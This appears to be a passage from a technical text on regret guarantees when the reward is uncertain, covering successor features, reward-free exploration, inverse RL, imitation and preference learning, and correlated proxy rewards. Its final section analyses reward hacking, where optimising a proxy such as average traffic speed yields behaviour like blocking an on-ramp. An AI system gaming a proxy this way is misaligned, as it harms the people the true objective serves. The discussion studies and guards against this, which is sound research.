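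The bound can be very loose. Suppose the planner in the left/right example has prepared only the left policy, which is optimal for r_R = 0, and r_R turns out to be 1. The bound on the entrywise difference gives 20, but the regret is zero. GPI goes right because going right once and then following the prepared policy, which can only stay in R, is worth 9. One prepared policy is enough here because improving it takes only one change.

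GPI can miss an improvement that requires two changes to a policy at once. Suppose that, under the new reward, going left earns 0.1 and going right leads to a room where pulling a lever earns 1. The only prepared policy goes left, and it would not pull the lever if it reached the room. Going right and then following that policy earns nothing, so GPI goes left and has a regret of 0.9.

The bound can also greatly overestimate how many policies to prepare. It guarantees a regret of at most 1 at γ = 0.9 only if every possible reward is within 0.05 of a solved one. That takes ten policies for a single unknown reward between 0 and 1, and 10⁸ for eight independent ones. The left/right example needs at most two policies, because going left and going right are each optimal across a wide range of rewards.

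### Working out the reward while acting

*Behaviour foundation models* extend this idea from a few prepared policies to a whole family. Before any reward is known, training on recorded behaviour produces a policy π_z for every weight vector z, along with its successor features. The usual way to choose z for a given reward is to label many states with their rewards and fit the weights by linear regression. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead learns the weights from the rewards it receives as it acts, so it needs no labelled dataset.

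After each step, their algorithm updates a regression estimate of the weights and a *confidence set*, a region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. It then follows the policy with the highest return under the most favourable weights in the set. This optimism is the opposite of minimax regret's worst-case reasoning, and it is reasonable here because the agent sees the rewards it collects. In the left/right example, an optimistic agent assumes that r_R is 1 and goes right. If r_R is 0, the agent loses 4.5 on the first run, then goes left and loses nothing more. Its total regret is at most 4.5 however many runs there are.

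For the general case, Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected total regret over n episodes grows no faster than d√n, up to logarithmic factors, so the average per episode falls towards zero. The proof assumes that:

- the policies and successor features are exact;
- the reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise that averages zero;
- the agent can solve its optimisation problem exactly;
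- the weights and features have bounded size;
- the agent changes policy only between episodes.

Errors in the representation weaken the result. Suppose the true reward can differ from the best weighted sum of features by ζ, and the successor features are wrong by up to ξ. The regret bound then has two additional terms, which grow as ζnd and ξn√(dn). The first grows in proportion to the number of episodes n, and the second grows faster, so the bound on average regret no longer falls to zero. This agrees with the basic bound, under which a reward error of ζ can add up to 2ζ/(1−γ) of regret in every episode. More experience won't remove this loss if the features can't represent the missing part of the reward.

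The second term grows faster than n because it includes the product of the two errors. If ζ is zero, the proof gives a term proportional to n instead. The regret in each episode is limited, so total regret can't grow faster than n. When both errors are present, the bound therefore eventually exceeds the largest possible regret and becomes uninformative.

Rupf and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the performance of the policy that the same model selects when given 50,000 labelled samples. Changing policy at every step, which the theorem doesn't cover, improved performance faster than changing it between episodes, though both versions eventually performed equally well. The benchmark policy comes from the same model and shares any errors in its features and policies, so these comparisons measure how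 well the agent identifies the task but not how far it is from the true optimum.

### Exploring before there is a reward

The planner may also have to learn the transitions before it knows the reward. In *reward-free exploration*, which Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the work has two phases:

1. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps and records states and actions, but sees no rewards.
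2. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and has to compute an ε-optimal policy from the recorded data alone.

With high probability, the same data must work for every reward function at once, including one an adversary picks after seeing the data. A method is better the fewer episodes K it needs. Jin and colleagues have in mind designers who keep revising a reward until it produces the behaviour they want, and who would otherwise have to collect new data after each revision.

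Their proof has the same three steps as the proof of the basic bound, but the errors are in the transitions instead of the reward. If the estimated model gives every policy's return to within ε under every reward, and the planner finds a policy that is ε-optimal in that model, then each step adds at most ε to the regret. The regret is therefore at most 3ε.

The agent can't learn every transition accurately, because some states may be almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. There are SH combinations of state and step, and reaching one can affect the return by at most H, so ignoring all the unlikely ones lowers the expected return by at most ε/2.

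For each state and step, the agent sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then gathers data by running policies drawn at random from those it found, trying all actions equally often at the target state. For any policy and any state that isn't ignored, the policy's probability of visiting the state and taking a given action is at most 2SAH times the probability of that state and action in the data, where A is the number of actions. This coverage guarantee also holds for policies that are optimal for rewards revealed later.

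Jin and colleagues prove that on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a further term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that any method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) dropped the separate search for each state and directly reduced the estimation error for all policies and rewards. By 2021 the upper bound had fallen to H³S²A/ε². In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove a lower bound that matches this up to constants and logarithmic factors for problems whose transition probabilities can change from step to step.

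The factor is S² rather than S because the reward is unknown. Learning a good policy for one known reward takes only on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. In the lower-bound proof of Jin and colleagues, the extra S comes from actions that lead to one of many states with nearly equal probabilities. For one known reward, the agent only has to estimate the average reward of each such action. To be ready for any reward on those states, it has to learn the whole distribution, and the number of samples this takes grows with the number of states.

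An agent needs fewer episodes if it knows in advance a list of M possible rewards. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that on the order of H³SA log M/ε² episodes are then enough to learn a near-optimal policy for every reward on the list. In each episode, the agent picks a reward from the list at random and follows an optimistic policy for it. All the rewards share the same estimated transitions. The agent regularly compares an optimistic and a conservative estimate of its performance on each reward, using fresh data for the conservative one, and then picks the rewards with the largest gaps between the two estimates more often.

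The leading terms give a sense of scale for 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1:

| What the agent knows while exploring | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | H³SA/ε² | 50 million |
| A list of 1,000 rewards | H³SA log M/ε² | 350 million |
| Nothing about the reward | H³S²A/ε² | 5 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison. Learning the 1,000 rewards one at a time would take 50 billion episodes by the same estimate, ten times as many as preparing for every possible reward. For extremely long lists, where log M exceeds S, the lower bound of Chen and Zhang is the same as for reward-free exploration, so having the list no longer helps.

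*Reward-agnostic* exploration covers the case where the reward comes from a fixed list of moderate length that the agent doesn't use while exploring. Ridel and Cohen show that the leading term is again about H³SA/ε², but their bound also has a second term of H⁴S²A/ε. In the example above, that second term is 5 billion, so the bound is no better than the one for reward-free exploration. The second term is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.001 here. An earlier algorithm had a far larger second term, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. Chen and Zhang's bound has no such term, but their agent needs to use the list as it explores.

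Ridel and Cohen start from an ideal exploration policy, whose occupancy μ\* maximises the sum of log μ(s, a) over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm heavily penalises neglecting any state-action pair. For any other policy's occupancy μ, the ratios μ/μ\* sum to at most SAH. This is because a small move from μ\* towards μ changes the sum of logarithms at a rate equal to the sum of the ratios minus SAH, and that rate can't be positive at a maximum. Finding μ\* exactly would require knowing the transitions, so their algorithm approximates this kind of coverage with a single run of an online learning method, whereas earlier work needed many separate runs.

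All these rates depend on the number of states, so they are useless for a robot with continuous joint angles. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) assumes instead that transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. The agent explores by rewarding itself for visiting states where its estimates are uncertain. The number of episodes it needs grows as d³H⁶/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of states.

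Reward-free exploration doesn't require the reward during data collection, but the planner still needs it to choose a policy. If the reward it receives is wrong by up to δ at every state-action pair, the regret bound rises from 3ε to 3ε + 2Hδ. If it receives only a feasible set of rewards, it can compute a minimax-regret policy in the estimated model. That policy's true maximum regret is at most 2ε above the computed value, because the estimated returns of the policy and the one it is compared with can each be wrong by ε. Data gathered while pursuing a single reward wouldn't support this guarantee, because they may include few visits to the states that a policy suited to a different reward would reach.

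## Regret bounds for rewards learned from demonstrations and preferences

In reward-free exploration, the planner eventually receives a reward function. Often nobody can write one down, and the planner has only expert demonstrations or a user's choices between pairs of outcomes. Such data can support guarantees even when they don't determine the reward, but many of these guarantees compare the planner's policy with a benchmark other than the optimal policy.

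### Matching an expert

Suppose that, as with successor features, the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s, a) of k known features, but the weights w are unknown. A policy's return is then w·μ, where μ lists its *feature counts*, the expected discounted totals of the features. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use them to learn from an expert without knowing the weights. Let μ_E be the expert's feature counts. If the learner finds a policy whose counts μ are within a distance ε of μ_E, then for every w of length at most 1,

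|w·μ_E − w·μ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ_E − μ‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The learner's return is therefore within ε of the expert's for all such weights, so the learner does not need to identify the correct ones.

To find such a policy, the learner builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights that maximize the expert's advantage over the best listed policy, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when this maximum advantage is at most ε. The maximum advantage equals the distance from μ_E to the counts of the nearest mixture of listed policies, so that mixture's counts are then within ε of the expert's.

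The learner also has to estimate μ_E from recorded runs. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

m ≥ k ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

complete runs are enough to estimate μ_E to within ε with probability at least 1−δ. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 runs. Returns can reach about 32 in that case, so an error of 1 is fairly small.

This guarantees a return close to the expert's, but not necessarily close to the optimal return. If the expert in the left/right example goes left and r_R is 1, a perfect imitator also goes left and gets the same return, with a regret of 4.5. In general, the learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus ε, so a planner can use this result to bound its own regret only if it can bound the expert's.

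### Playing against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, let the learner do better than the expert where possible. They assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which means that the designer knows more of each feature is good but not how to trade one off against another. The learner solves

max over policies of (min over w of w·(μ − μ_E)).

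The value of this game is never negative, because copying the expert scores 0 under every weighting. If the value is v > 0, the learner beats the expert by at least v under any weighting.

Suppose there are two features and the expert's counts are 4 and 4. One alternative policy has counts of 10 and 0, and another has 0 and 10. Choosing between the alternatives with a fair coin toss gives expected counts of 5 and 5, which beats the expert by 1 under every weighting, while a learner that only matched the expert would still return 4. However, if only the first feature matters, the best policy returns 10, so the coin toss has a regret of 5.

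The learner can improve on the expert only if no feasible reward makes the expert's behaviour optimal. In the left/right example, an expert who goes left is optimal if r_R is 0, so a learner who can't rule out that value also goes left. If the learner knows that r_R is at least 0.6, it goes right and gains at least 0.9.

The game resembles minimax regret, except that the rival policy is always the expert's, so the adversary chooses only the reward. A linear program like those used for maximin can therefore solve it.

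### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the reward itself from an expert's behaviour. Suppose that the expert acts optimally in every state and the planner knows the transitions. The feasible rewards are then exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − c(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′, V is any function of the state, and c is zero for actions the expert takes and at least zero for all others. To see why, take any reward for which the expert is optimal and let V(s) be the expert's return from s. The loss from taking action a once and then following the expert is c(s, a), which can't be negative. Conversely, under any reward of this form the expert's return from s is V(s), and no single change of action improves it.

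The terms with V are potential shaping, which doesn't change how policies compare. The losses c do affect the comparison, but observing an optimal expert establishes only that they aren't negative. If c is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the resulting reward is consistent with any behaviour.

This ambiguity causes no regret if the planner acts in the same environment as the expert, because the expert's policy is optimal for every feasible reward and the planner can copy it. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the expert in the left/right example went right, which shows that r_R is between 0.5 and 1, and the planner then gains a third option that gives a known reward of 0.8 at every later step. The new option is worth 7.2, while going right is worth between 4.5 and 9. Copying the expert now has a maximum regret of 2.7. Going right with probability 0.4 and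 otherwise taking the new option reduces the maximum regret to 1.08.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible set for tasks of H steps. They let the planner query any state and action at any step. They require every reward in the true set to be within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. This takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of S has the same cause as in reward-free exploration. By the basic bound, a maximum regret computed over the estimated set is then at most 2Hε too low. More samples make the estimate more accurate without shrinking the feasible set itself.

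### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

People make mistakes, so IRL methods usually assume a noisy demonstrator. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally. A larger β means fewer mistakes.

Mistakes are informative under this model because those that lose more reward are rarer. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the left/right example goes right 71% of the time if r_R is 0.6 and 99% of the time if it is 1. The frequency therefore determines r_R, whereas a perfect demonstrator would go right every time in both cases. More generally, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* notes that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next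 states. A planner with the correct model and enough data can therefore recover the ranking of all policies.

In that paper, Skalse and Abate study what happens when the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. They call one model ε-robust to another if a learner that assumes the first, while the demonstrator follows the second, always infers a reward within ε of the true one. They measure the error with a STARC distance, which is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. Their definition also requires that the learner would be within ε if its model were correct, and that it never sees behaviour its model rules out. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

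The left/right example shows how this can happen. Suppose r_R is 1 and the planner assumes a very noisy demonstrator, with β = 0.01. The model predicts that the demonstrator goes right 51.1% of the time. If a slight habit of turning left lowers the true figure to 49%, the planner infers that r_R is about 0.06 and goes left, with a regret of 4.5. The same habit would have much less effect if β were 1, because the demonstrator's preference would be far stronger than the habit.

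An error in the assumed discount factor can also be serious. Suppose the planner assumes 0.9 but the demonstrator uses 0.89. Rewards that differ by shaping can't be told apart from behaviour, so the planner may infer a reward that includes shaping with a factor of 0.9 and Φ(R) = 100. At the true discount factor, the shaping no longer cancels. It adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 for every step that ends in R, which raises the apparent value of going right by about 9, enough to make right look better than left even if r_R is 0. The planner can avoid this error if it knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the shaped reward has an entry of about 90. Skalse and Abate allow for such knowledge by defining robustness relative to a set of possible rewards.

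Learning how the demonstrator makes decisions from the same demonstrations doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring the simplest joint explanation can't identify both a person's reward and how they make decisions. Feature matching needs no model of the demonstrator, so errors in such a model don't affect its guarantee. But a learner that matches a poor demonstrator may perform just as poorly.

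### Imitation in an unknown environment

The early work on feature matching assumed that the learner knows the transitions or has data that cover the environment well. In *adversarial imitation learning*, the learner plays a version of Syed and Schapire's game while also learning the transitions. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the learner N recorded expert runs, K practice episodes without rewards, a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards and a set 𝓟 of candidate transition models. Each round has three steps:

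1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Choose a reward under which the expert has done better than the learner's policies so far, using an online learning method that performs nearly as well over all rounds as the best fixed choice.
3. Keep every transition model that explains the practice data almost as well as the best one does. Choose the policy with the highest return under the current reward in the most favourable of these models.

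The final policy is a random draw from the K policies. Its guarantee concerns the worst reward r̃ in 𝓡. Write G(r) for the expert's return minus the learner's return in some round, both under reward r, and let r_k be the reward chosen in that round. Then

G(r̃) = [G(r̃) − G(r_k)] + G(r_k).

The bracketed term is the *reward error*, which is the gap in return between the expert and the learner under the worst reward, minus the same gap under the chosen reward. Its average over rounds is small when the learner has enough demonstrations to estimate the expert's return and enough rounds to choose good rewards. The last term, the *policy error*, is how far the learner falls short of the expert under a reward it already has, so more practice in the environment reduces this error.

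If the total reward in a run lies between 0 and 1 and the true reward belongs to 𝓡, a gap of at most ε to the expert takes on the order of

σ_E² log|𝓡|/ε² + log|𝓡|/ε

demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. Here σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward over the candidates in 𝓡. The number of practice episodes depends in a similar way on the variance of the learner's own returns and on how hard the transition models are to tell apart. Neither number grows with the length of the task except through logarithms. If the true reward is outside 𝓡 but within δ of a member at every step, the gap can be larger by up to 2Hδ.

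Li and colleagues compare the adversarial method with *behavioural cloning*, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. For a stochastic expert, cloning requires a number of demonstrations that grows with log|Π|, where Π is the set of candidate policies. The adversarial method therefore needs fewer demonstrations when the possible rewards are much simpler than the possible policies. With only one candidate reward it needs none, since the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. When a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, cloning needs fewer demonstrations, growing as 1/ε compared with 1/ε² for the adversarial method, because the adversarial learner has to estimate the expert's average return despite the randomness.

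They also prove lower bounds, but the one for practice episodes is weak in most practical cases. Its main term contains a factor of e^(−N), so with only 10 demonstrations it is already about 22,000 times smaller than with none. Their experiments used 64 expert runs for each simulated robot. These are average returns over three random seeds:

| Robot | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Best earlier adversarial method tested | New method |
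|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

The new method nearly matches the expert on Humanoid, where the others fail, but makes little difference on the two simpler robots. The results measure how close each method comes to the expert, and a better policy than the expert's may exist in every case.

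### Choosing a policy from comparisons

A user who compares outcomes can provide information about options that no expert would choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the user prefers one run to another depends on the difference between their returns. The planner can therefore score each candidate reward by its *likelihood*, the probability it assigns to all the user's answers.

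The planner can keep a *confidence set* C of every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a margin of the highest, rather than only the most likely candidate. With M candidates, a margin of ln(M/δ) is enough for C to contain the true reward with probability at least 1−δ. This holds because the ratio of a wrong candidate's likelihood to the true reward's averages at most 1 over the possible answers, so it exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M. Adding these probabilities over all candidates shows that C excludes the true reward with probability at most δ. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 9.9.

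Comparisons depend only on differences in return, so the planner scores each policy relative to a fixed baseline with occupancy f₀. The *pessimistic* choice is the policy f with the highest worst-case advantage over the baseline,

L(f) = min over r in C of r·(f − f₀).

The pessimistic planner applies maximin to advantages. Maximin adds no caution when every reward has the same independent error. But a confidence set is wider for unfamiliar behaviour than for familiar behaviour, so the planner avoids policies that look good only because there is little evidence about them.

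Let f be the pessimistic choice, g any other policy and r the true reward, which we assume is in C. The true advantage of f is at least L(f), and L(f) is at least L(g). Therefore

r·g − r·f ≤ r·(g − f₀) − L(g).

The right-hand side is the amount by which the planner might underestimate g. It doesn't depend on how uncertain the planner is about f, the policy it chose. The planner is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This guarantee bounds regret only if the data cover an optimal policy well.

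*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that optimising the most likely reward can fail in cases where the pessimistic choice succeeds.

### Coverage of the policy compared against

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, show how the underestimate depends on coverage in a *contextual bandit*, a one-step problem in which the planner sees a context x, such as a user's question, and picks an action a, such as a reply. Let π_ref(a|x) be the frequency of action a in the data for context x. The coverage coefficient of a policy π that picks a single action in each context is

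C(π) = average over contexts of 1/π_ref(π(x)|x).

An action that makes up 10% of the data in every context has a coefficient of 10, so a *larger* coefficient means worse coverage.

An error in the learned reward that is the same for all actions in a context doesn't affect which one looks best. We therefore subtract from the error its average over the data in each context, and write τ for the root-mean-square of the remaining error e. The error in the estimated return of π is then at most

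τ √(C(π) − 1).

To prove this, we write the average error on the actions π would pick as an average of e over the data, weighting each data point by 1/π_ref(a|x) − 1 if π would pick its action and by −1 otherwise. Subtracting 1 from every weight doesn't change the average, because e averages to zero over the data. The mean square of the weights is C(π) − 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound. The same argument works for longer tasks, with occupancies in place of action frequencies.

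Lee and colleagues subtract this quantity from each policy's estimated return and choose the policy with the highest result. The chosen policy's regret is at most 2τ√(C\* − 1), where C\* is the coefficient of an optimal policy. Maximising the learned reward without the subtraction gives a similar bound, but with C\* replaced by a coefficient that covers every action that is best under some candidate reward.

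In a problem with one context, the difference can be large:

| Action | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Learned reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 99% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| b | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The learned reward is correct on 99% of the data and has a mean squared error of 0.01. Maximising it leads to b, with a regret of 0.5 and a bound of 1.98, while the penalised choice is a, with no regret and a bound of 0.02. If b never appeared in the data, the learned reward could have zero measured error and still lead to the wrong action.

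Pessimism can also cause regret when the learned reward is correct. Suppose the true reward of b is 1, as learned, but the planner still has only the guarantee that τ is at most 0.1. It chooses a again, and its regret is now 0.5. This is consistent with the regret bound, since the optimal action's coefficient is 100.

### Comparisons and numerical ratings

Even when numerical ratings are available, a planner can learn from the differences between ratings in the same context. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which this is essential. There are two contexts, and the first has rewards that are 0.75 higher for both actions. Action a is better than b by 0.125 in each context, but a makes up only 25% of the data in the first context and 75% in the second. The planner has two candidate reward functions, neither of which depends on the context:

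| Candidate | Reward of a | Reward of b | Mean squared error on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct difference | 0.125 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Wrong order | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.11 |

Fitting the ratings favours the second candidate, because b appears mostly in the context where everything scores well. The planner then chooses b and incurs regret 0.125, and more data make this mistake more certain. Fitting differences within each context removes the extra 0.75 and identifies the first candidate.

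Fitting differences discards useful information when the candidates can represent the ratings exactly and the data rarely contain both of the actions that matter in the same context. In simulated problems of this kind, fitting the ratings gave lower regret. Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on choosing between responses from a language model, using scores from three existing reward models as the ratings. With at least 64 rated responses for each prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512 responses, regret was 10% to 24% lower.

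### A lower bound when no candidate is correct

Differences remove only the errors that all actions in a context share. If none of the candidates has the right differences either, Lee and colleagues prove that no method can avoid some regret in the worst case. Their lower bound uses these quantities:

- F is a finite class of candidate reward functions, and |F| is their number.
- ε is the *misfit*, the smallest mean squared error that any candidate in F achieves against the true reward. The average is over contexts and actions as they occur in the data.
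- C is a coverage constant. The coefficient of an optimal policy is at most C.
- N is the number of rated actions in the data.
- R_max is the largest possible reward, and the smallest is 0.

For every learning method, there is a problem of this kind and a true reward for which the expected regret is at least

(1/48) [ √(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N) ].

With probability at least 1/8, the regret is at least half this amount. The theorem requires C ≥ 2, ε ≤ R_max²/(32C) and N ≥ C log₂|F|.

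The proof splits the contexts into two groups of equal probability. Every context has a common action with a fixed average reward and a rare action, with frequency 1/C, that is slightly better or worse. In the first group, F includes both possibilities, but the difference is too small to detect reliably from N noisy ratings. This produces the second term, which shrinks as N grows.

In the second group, every candidate in F treats the two actions as equal, although they differ by √(2Cε). This difference can be much larger than √ε because the rare action makes up so little of the data that the difference adds only ½ × (1/C) × 2Cε = ε to the mean squared error. The proof spreads this group over so many contexts that the learner sees too few ratings in each to tell which action is better. A learner that guesses wrong in a fixed share of these contexts has regret proportional to √(Cε).

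For example, with R_max = 1, C = 10, 1,024 candidates, a misfit of 0.0025 (a typical error of 0.05) and 10,000 ratings, the formula gives a minimum expected regret of about 0.005. The proof gives a sharper constant for the first term, which raises this minimum to 0.030. With that constant and a million ratings, the minimum is still 0.028, because almost all of it comes from the misfit.

More data can still help in a particular problem. The number of contexts in the proof grows with N, to more than 1,000 in the example with 10,000 ratings. If the number of contexts is fixed, a learner that is free to abandon F could eventually learn the right action in each one. The theorem is also limited to one-step problems with numerical ratings, so it doesn't cover comparisons.

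The result is consistent with the earlier basic bound, which uses the largest error instead of the average. The largest error in the construction is √(2Cε), or 0.22 in the example, so the basic bound limits the regret of a one-step problem to 0.45. Poor coverage matters because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare action is large. If a planner can bound the largest error directly, the regret bound needs no additional factor for coverage.

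Lee and colleagues also give an upper bound of the same form for pessimism, as long as the number of ratings per context is bounded. The planner must know π_ref and a useful limit on ε in advance to achieve this bound. The paper discloses that AI tools helped produce the proofs and that at least two authors checked each AI-generated proof.

### Learning while acting with a reference policy

A planner that can collect new ratings as it acts doesn't depend on coverage in the same way, because it can try the actions it is unsure about. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study this case for an objective common in training language models. The learner maximises

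expected reward − KL(π, π_ref)/η,

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π departs from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a|x) e^(ηR(x, a)), where R is the true reward. A larger η allows greater departures.

They measure misfit by ζ, the smallest error that any candidate can guarantee at *every* context and action. In each round, the learner fits a reward to the ratings so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty together with ζ, and follows the policy that is best for this optimistic reward. In a one-step problem, its total regret over T rounds is, with high probability, at most on the order of

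η [ d log(|F|T/δ) + Tζ² ].

The *eluder dimension* d measures how often the learner can encounter an action on which candidates disagree even though they agree on earlier actions. If d grows slowly with T, the average regret falls towards a constant times ηζ².

The bound depends on the square of the misfit because the penalty makes the objective smooth. Suppose two actions have equal true rewards and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/2. The learned reward is 0.1 too high for one action and 0.1 too low for the other. With η = 1, the learner picks the overrated action 55% of the time, which lowers the penalised objective by about 0.005. The three-step argument behind the basic bound also works for this objective, but only limits the loss to 0.2. The basic bound is tighter when η is large. At η = 100, for example, ηζ² is 1, while the basic bound is still 0.2.

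This regret is relative to the best *penalised* policy. A bound comparing the learner's plain expected reward with that of another policy g must also include g's penalty, which is at most ln C(g)/η. The bound therefore still depends on coverage, but only logarithmically. If C(g) = 100, the extra term is 0.046 at η = 100, but 4.6 at η = 1, which makes the bound useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Raising η shrinks this term but increases the misfit term.

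For tasks of H steps, the misfit term grows to ηH³Tζ², up to logarithmic factors, and ζ also has to cover errors in the estimated value of later states. With H = 10 this is 1,000ηζ² per episode, so the candidates have to be very accurate for the bound to be useful. The learner also needs to know ζ. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running versions of the algorithm with different guesses and using a standard method to select among them. Their proofs assume numerical ratings with noise that rarely takes extreme values. They leave learning from preferences to future work.

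## Proxy rewards that agree with the true reward only on familiar behaviour

The bounds of Hong and colleagues require a candidate reward that is accurate for every context and action, which few designers can promise. Designers usually write a reward with some typical behaviour in mind, and it may be sensible for that behaviour but badly wrong for anything else. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee from this weaker kind of agreement with the true reward.

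One example is the merging-traffic task described earlier, where the proxy is average speed and the true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. This stops being true when a controlled car blocks the on-ramp, because highway traffic speeds up while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

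Let f₀ be the occupancy measure of a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. Occupancy measures sum to 1 in this section, so a return is a weighted average of the rewards at each step. Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true reward r and the proxy r̂ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. We standardise both rewards:

z = (r − r·f₀)/σ and ẑ = (r̂ − r̂·f₀)/σ̂.

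Under the reference policy, z and ẑ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is *ρ-correlated* with the true reward if the product zẑ has mean ρ under that policy, where ρ > 0.

This definition puts no limit on the proxy's error in states the reference policy never visits. Suppose the reference policy in the left/right example always goes left. A proxy that is correct in the start state and in L then has a correlation of 1, whatever value it gives to R. If it sets r_R to 1 and the true value is −1,000, the proxy's optimal policy goes right and loses about 900 per step. Laidlaw and colleagues chose correlation because they found that in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful δ exists for the basic bound.

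They then define *reward hacking* as optimising a correlated proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. The reference policy is a natural threshold because a designer whose new policy does worse would have done better to keep the reference. By this definition, a policy can have large regret without reward hacking. For example, if r_R is 1, a planner who stays with the left policy gets only half of the achievable return but does no worse than the reference.

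Rewards learned from data can also qualify. If the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of σ², its correlation with the true reward is at least 1−ε. (The same assumption in fact gives √(1−ε), which is slightly higher.)

### A lower bound on the true improvement

For a new policy with occupancy f, let x = ẑ·f be its gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in units of σ̂. Its gain in true return, in units of σ, is z·f. The planner can measure x but not z·f. The link between them is the *χ² divergence*, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy is from the reference policy's:

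χ² = Σ (f − f₀)²/f₀.

The sum runs over state-action pairs. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let e = ẑ − ρz. Under the reference policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ².
2. Since e·f₀ = 0, we can write e·f as the sum of e√f₀ × (f − f₀)/√f₀ over all pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1−ρ²) × √χ².
3. But e·f is also equal to x − ρ(z·f). Rearranging gives

true improvement ≥ (x − √((1−ρ²)χ²))/ρ.

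If the new policy visits any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, as going right does in the example above, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. For pairs the reference policy does visit, their contribution to χ² depends on how rarely it visits them. In a contextual bandit, χ² for a policy that picks one action per context is C(π) − 1, which is the same coverage penalty that Lee and colleagues subtract from a learned reward.

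A weakly correlated proxy guarantees little improvement, even though the bound divides by ρ. The proxy gain x is at most √χ², so the guaranteed improvement is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1−ρ²))/ρ. That factor is 0.5 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.05 when ρ is 0.1.

To use the bound, the planner maximises

r̂·f − σ̂√(1−ρ²) × √χ².

Keeping the reference policy gives a guaranteed improvement of 0, so a planner who solves this problem exactly, with the correct ρ, never does worse than the reference but may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1 there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. For every such ρ, they also construct problems where maximising the bound leads to an optimal policy.

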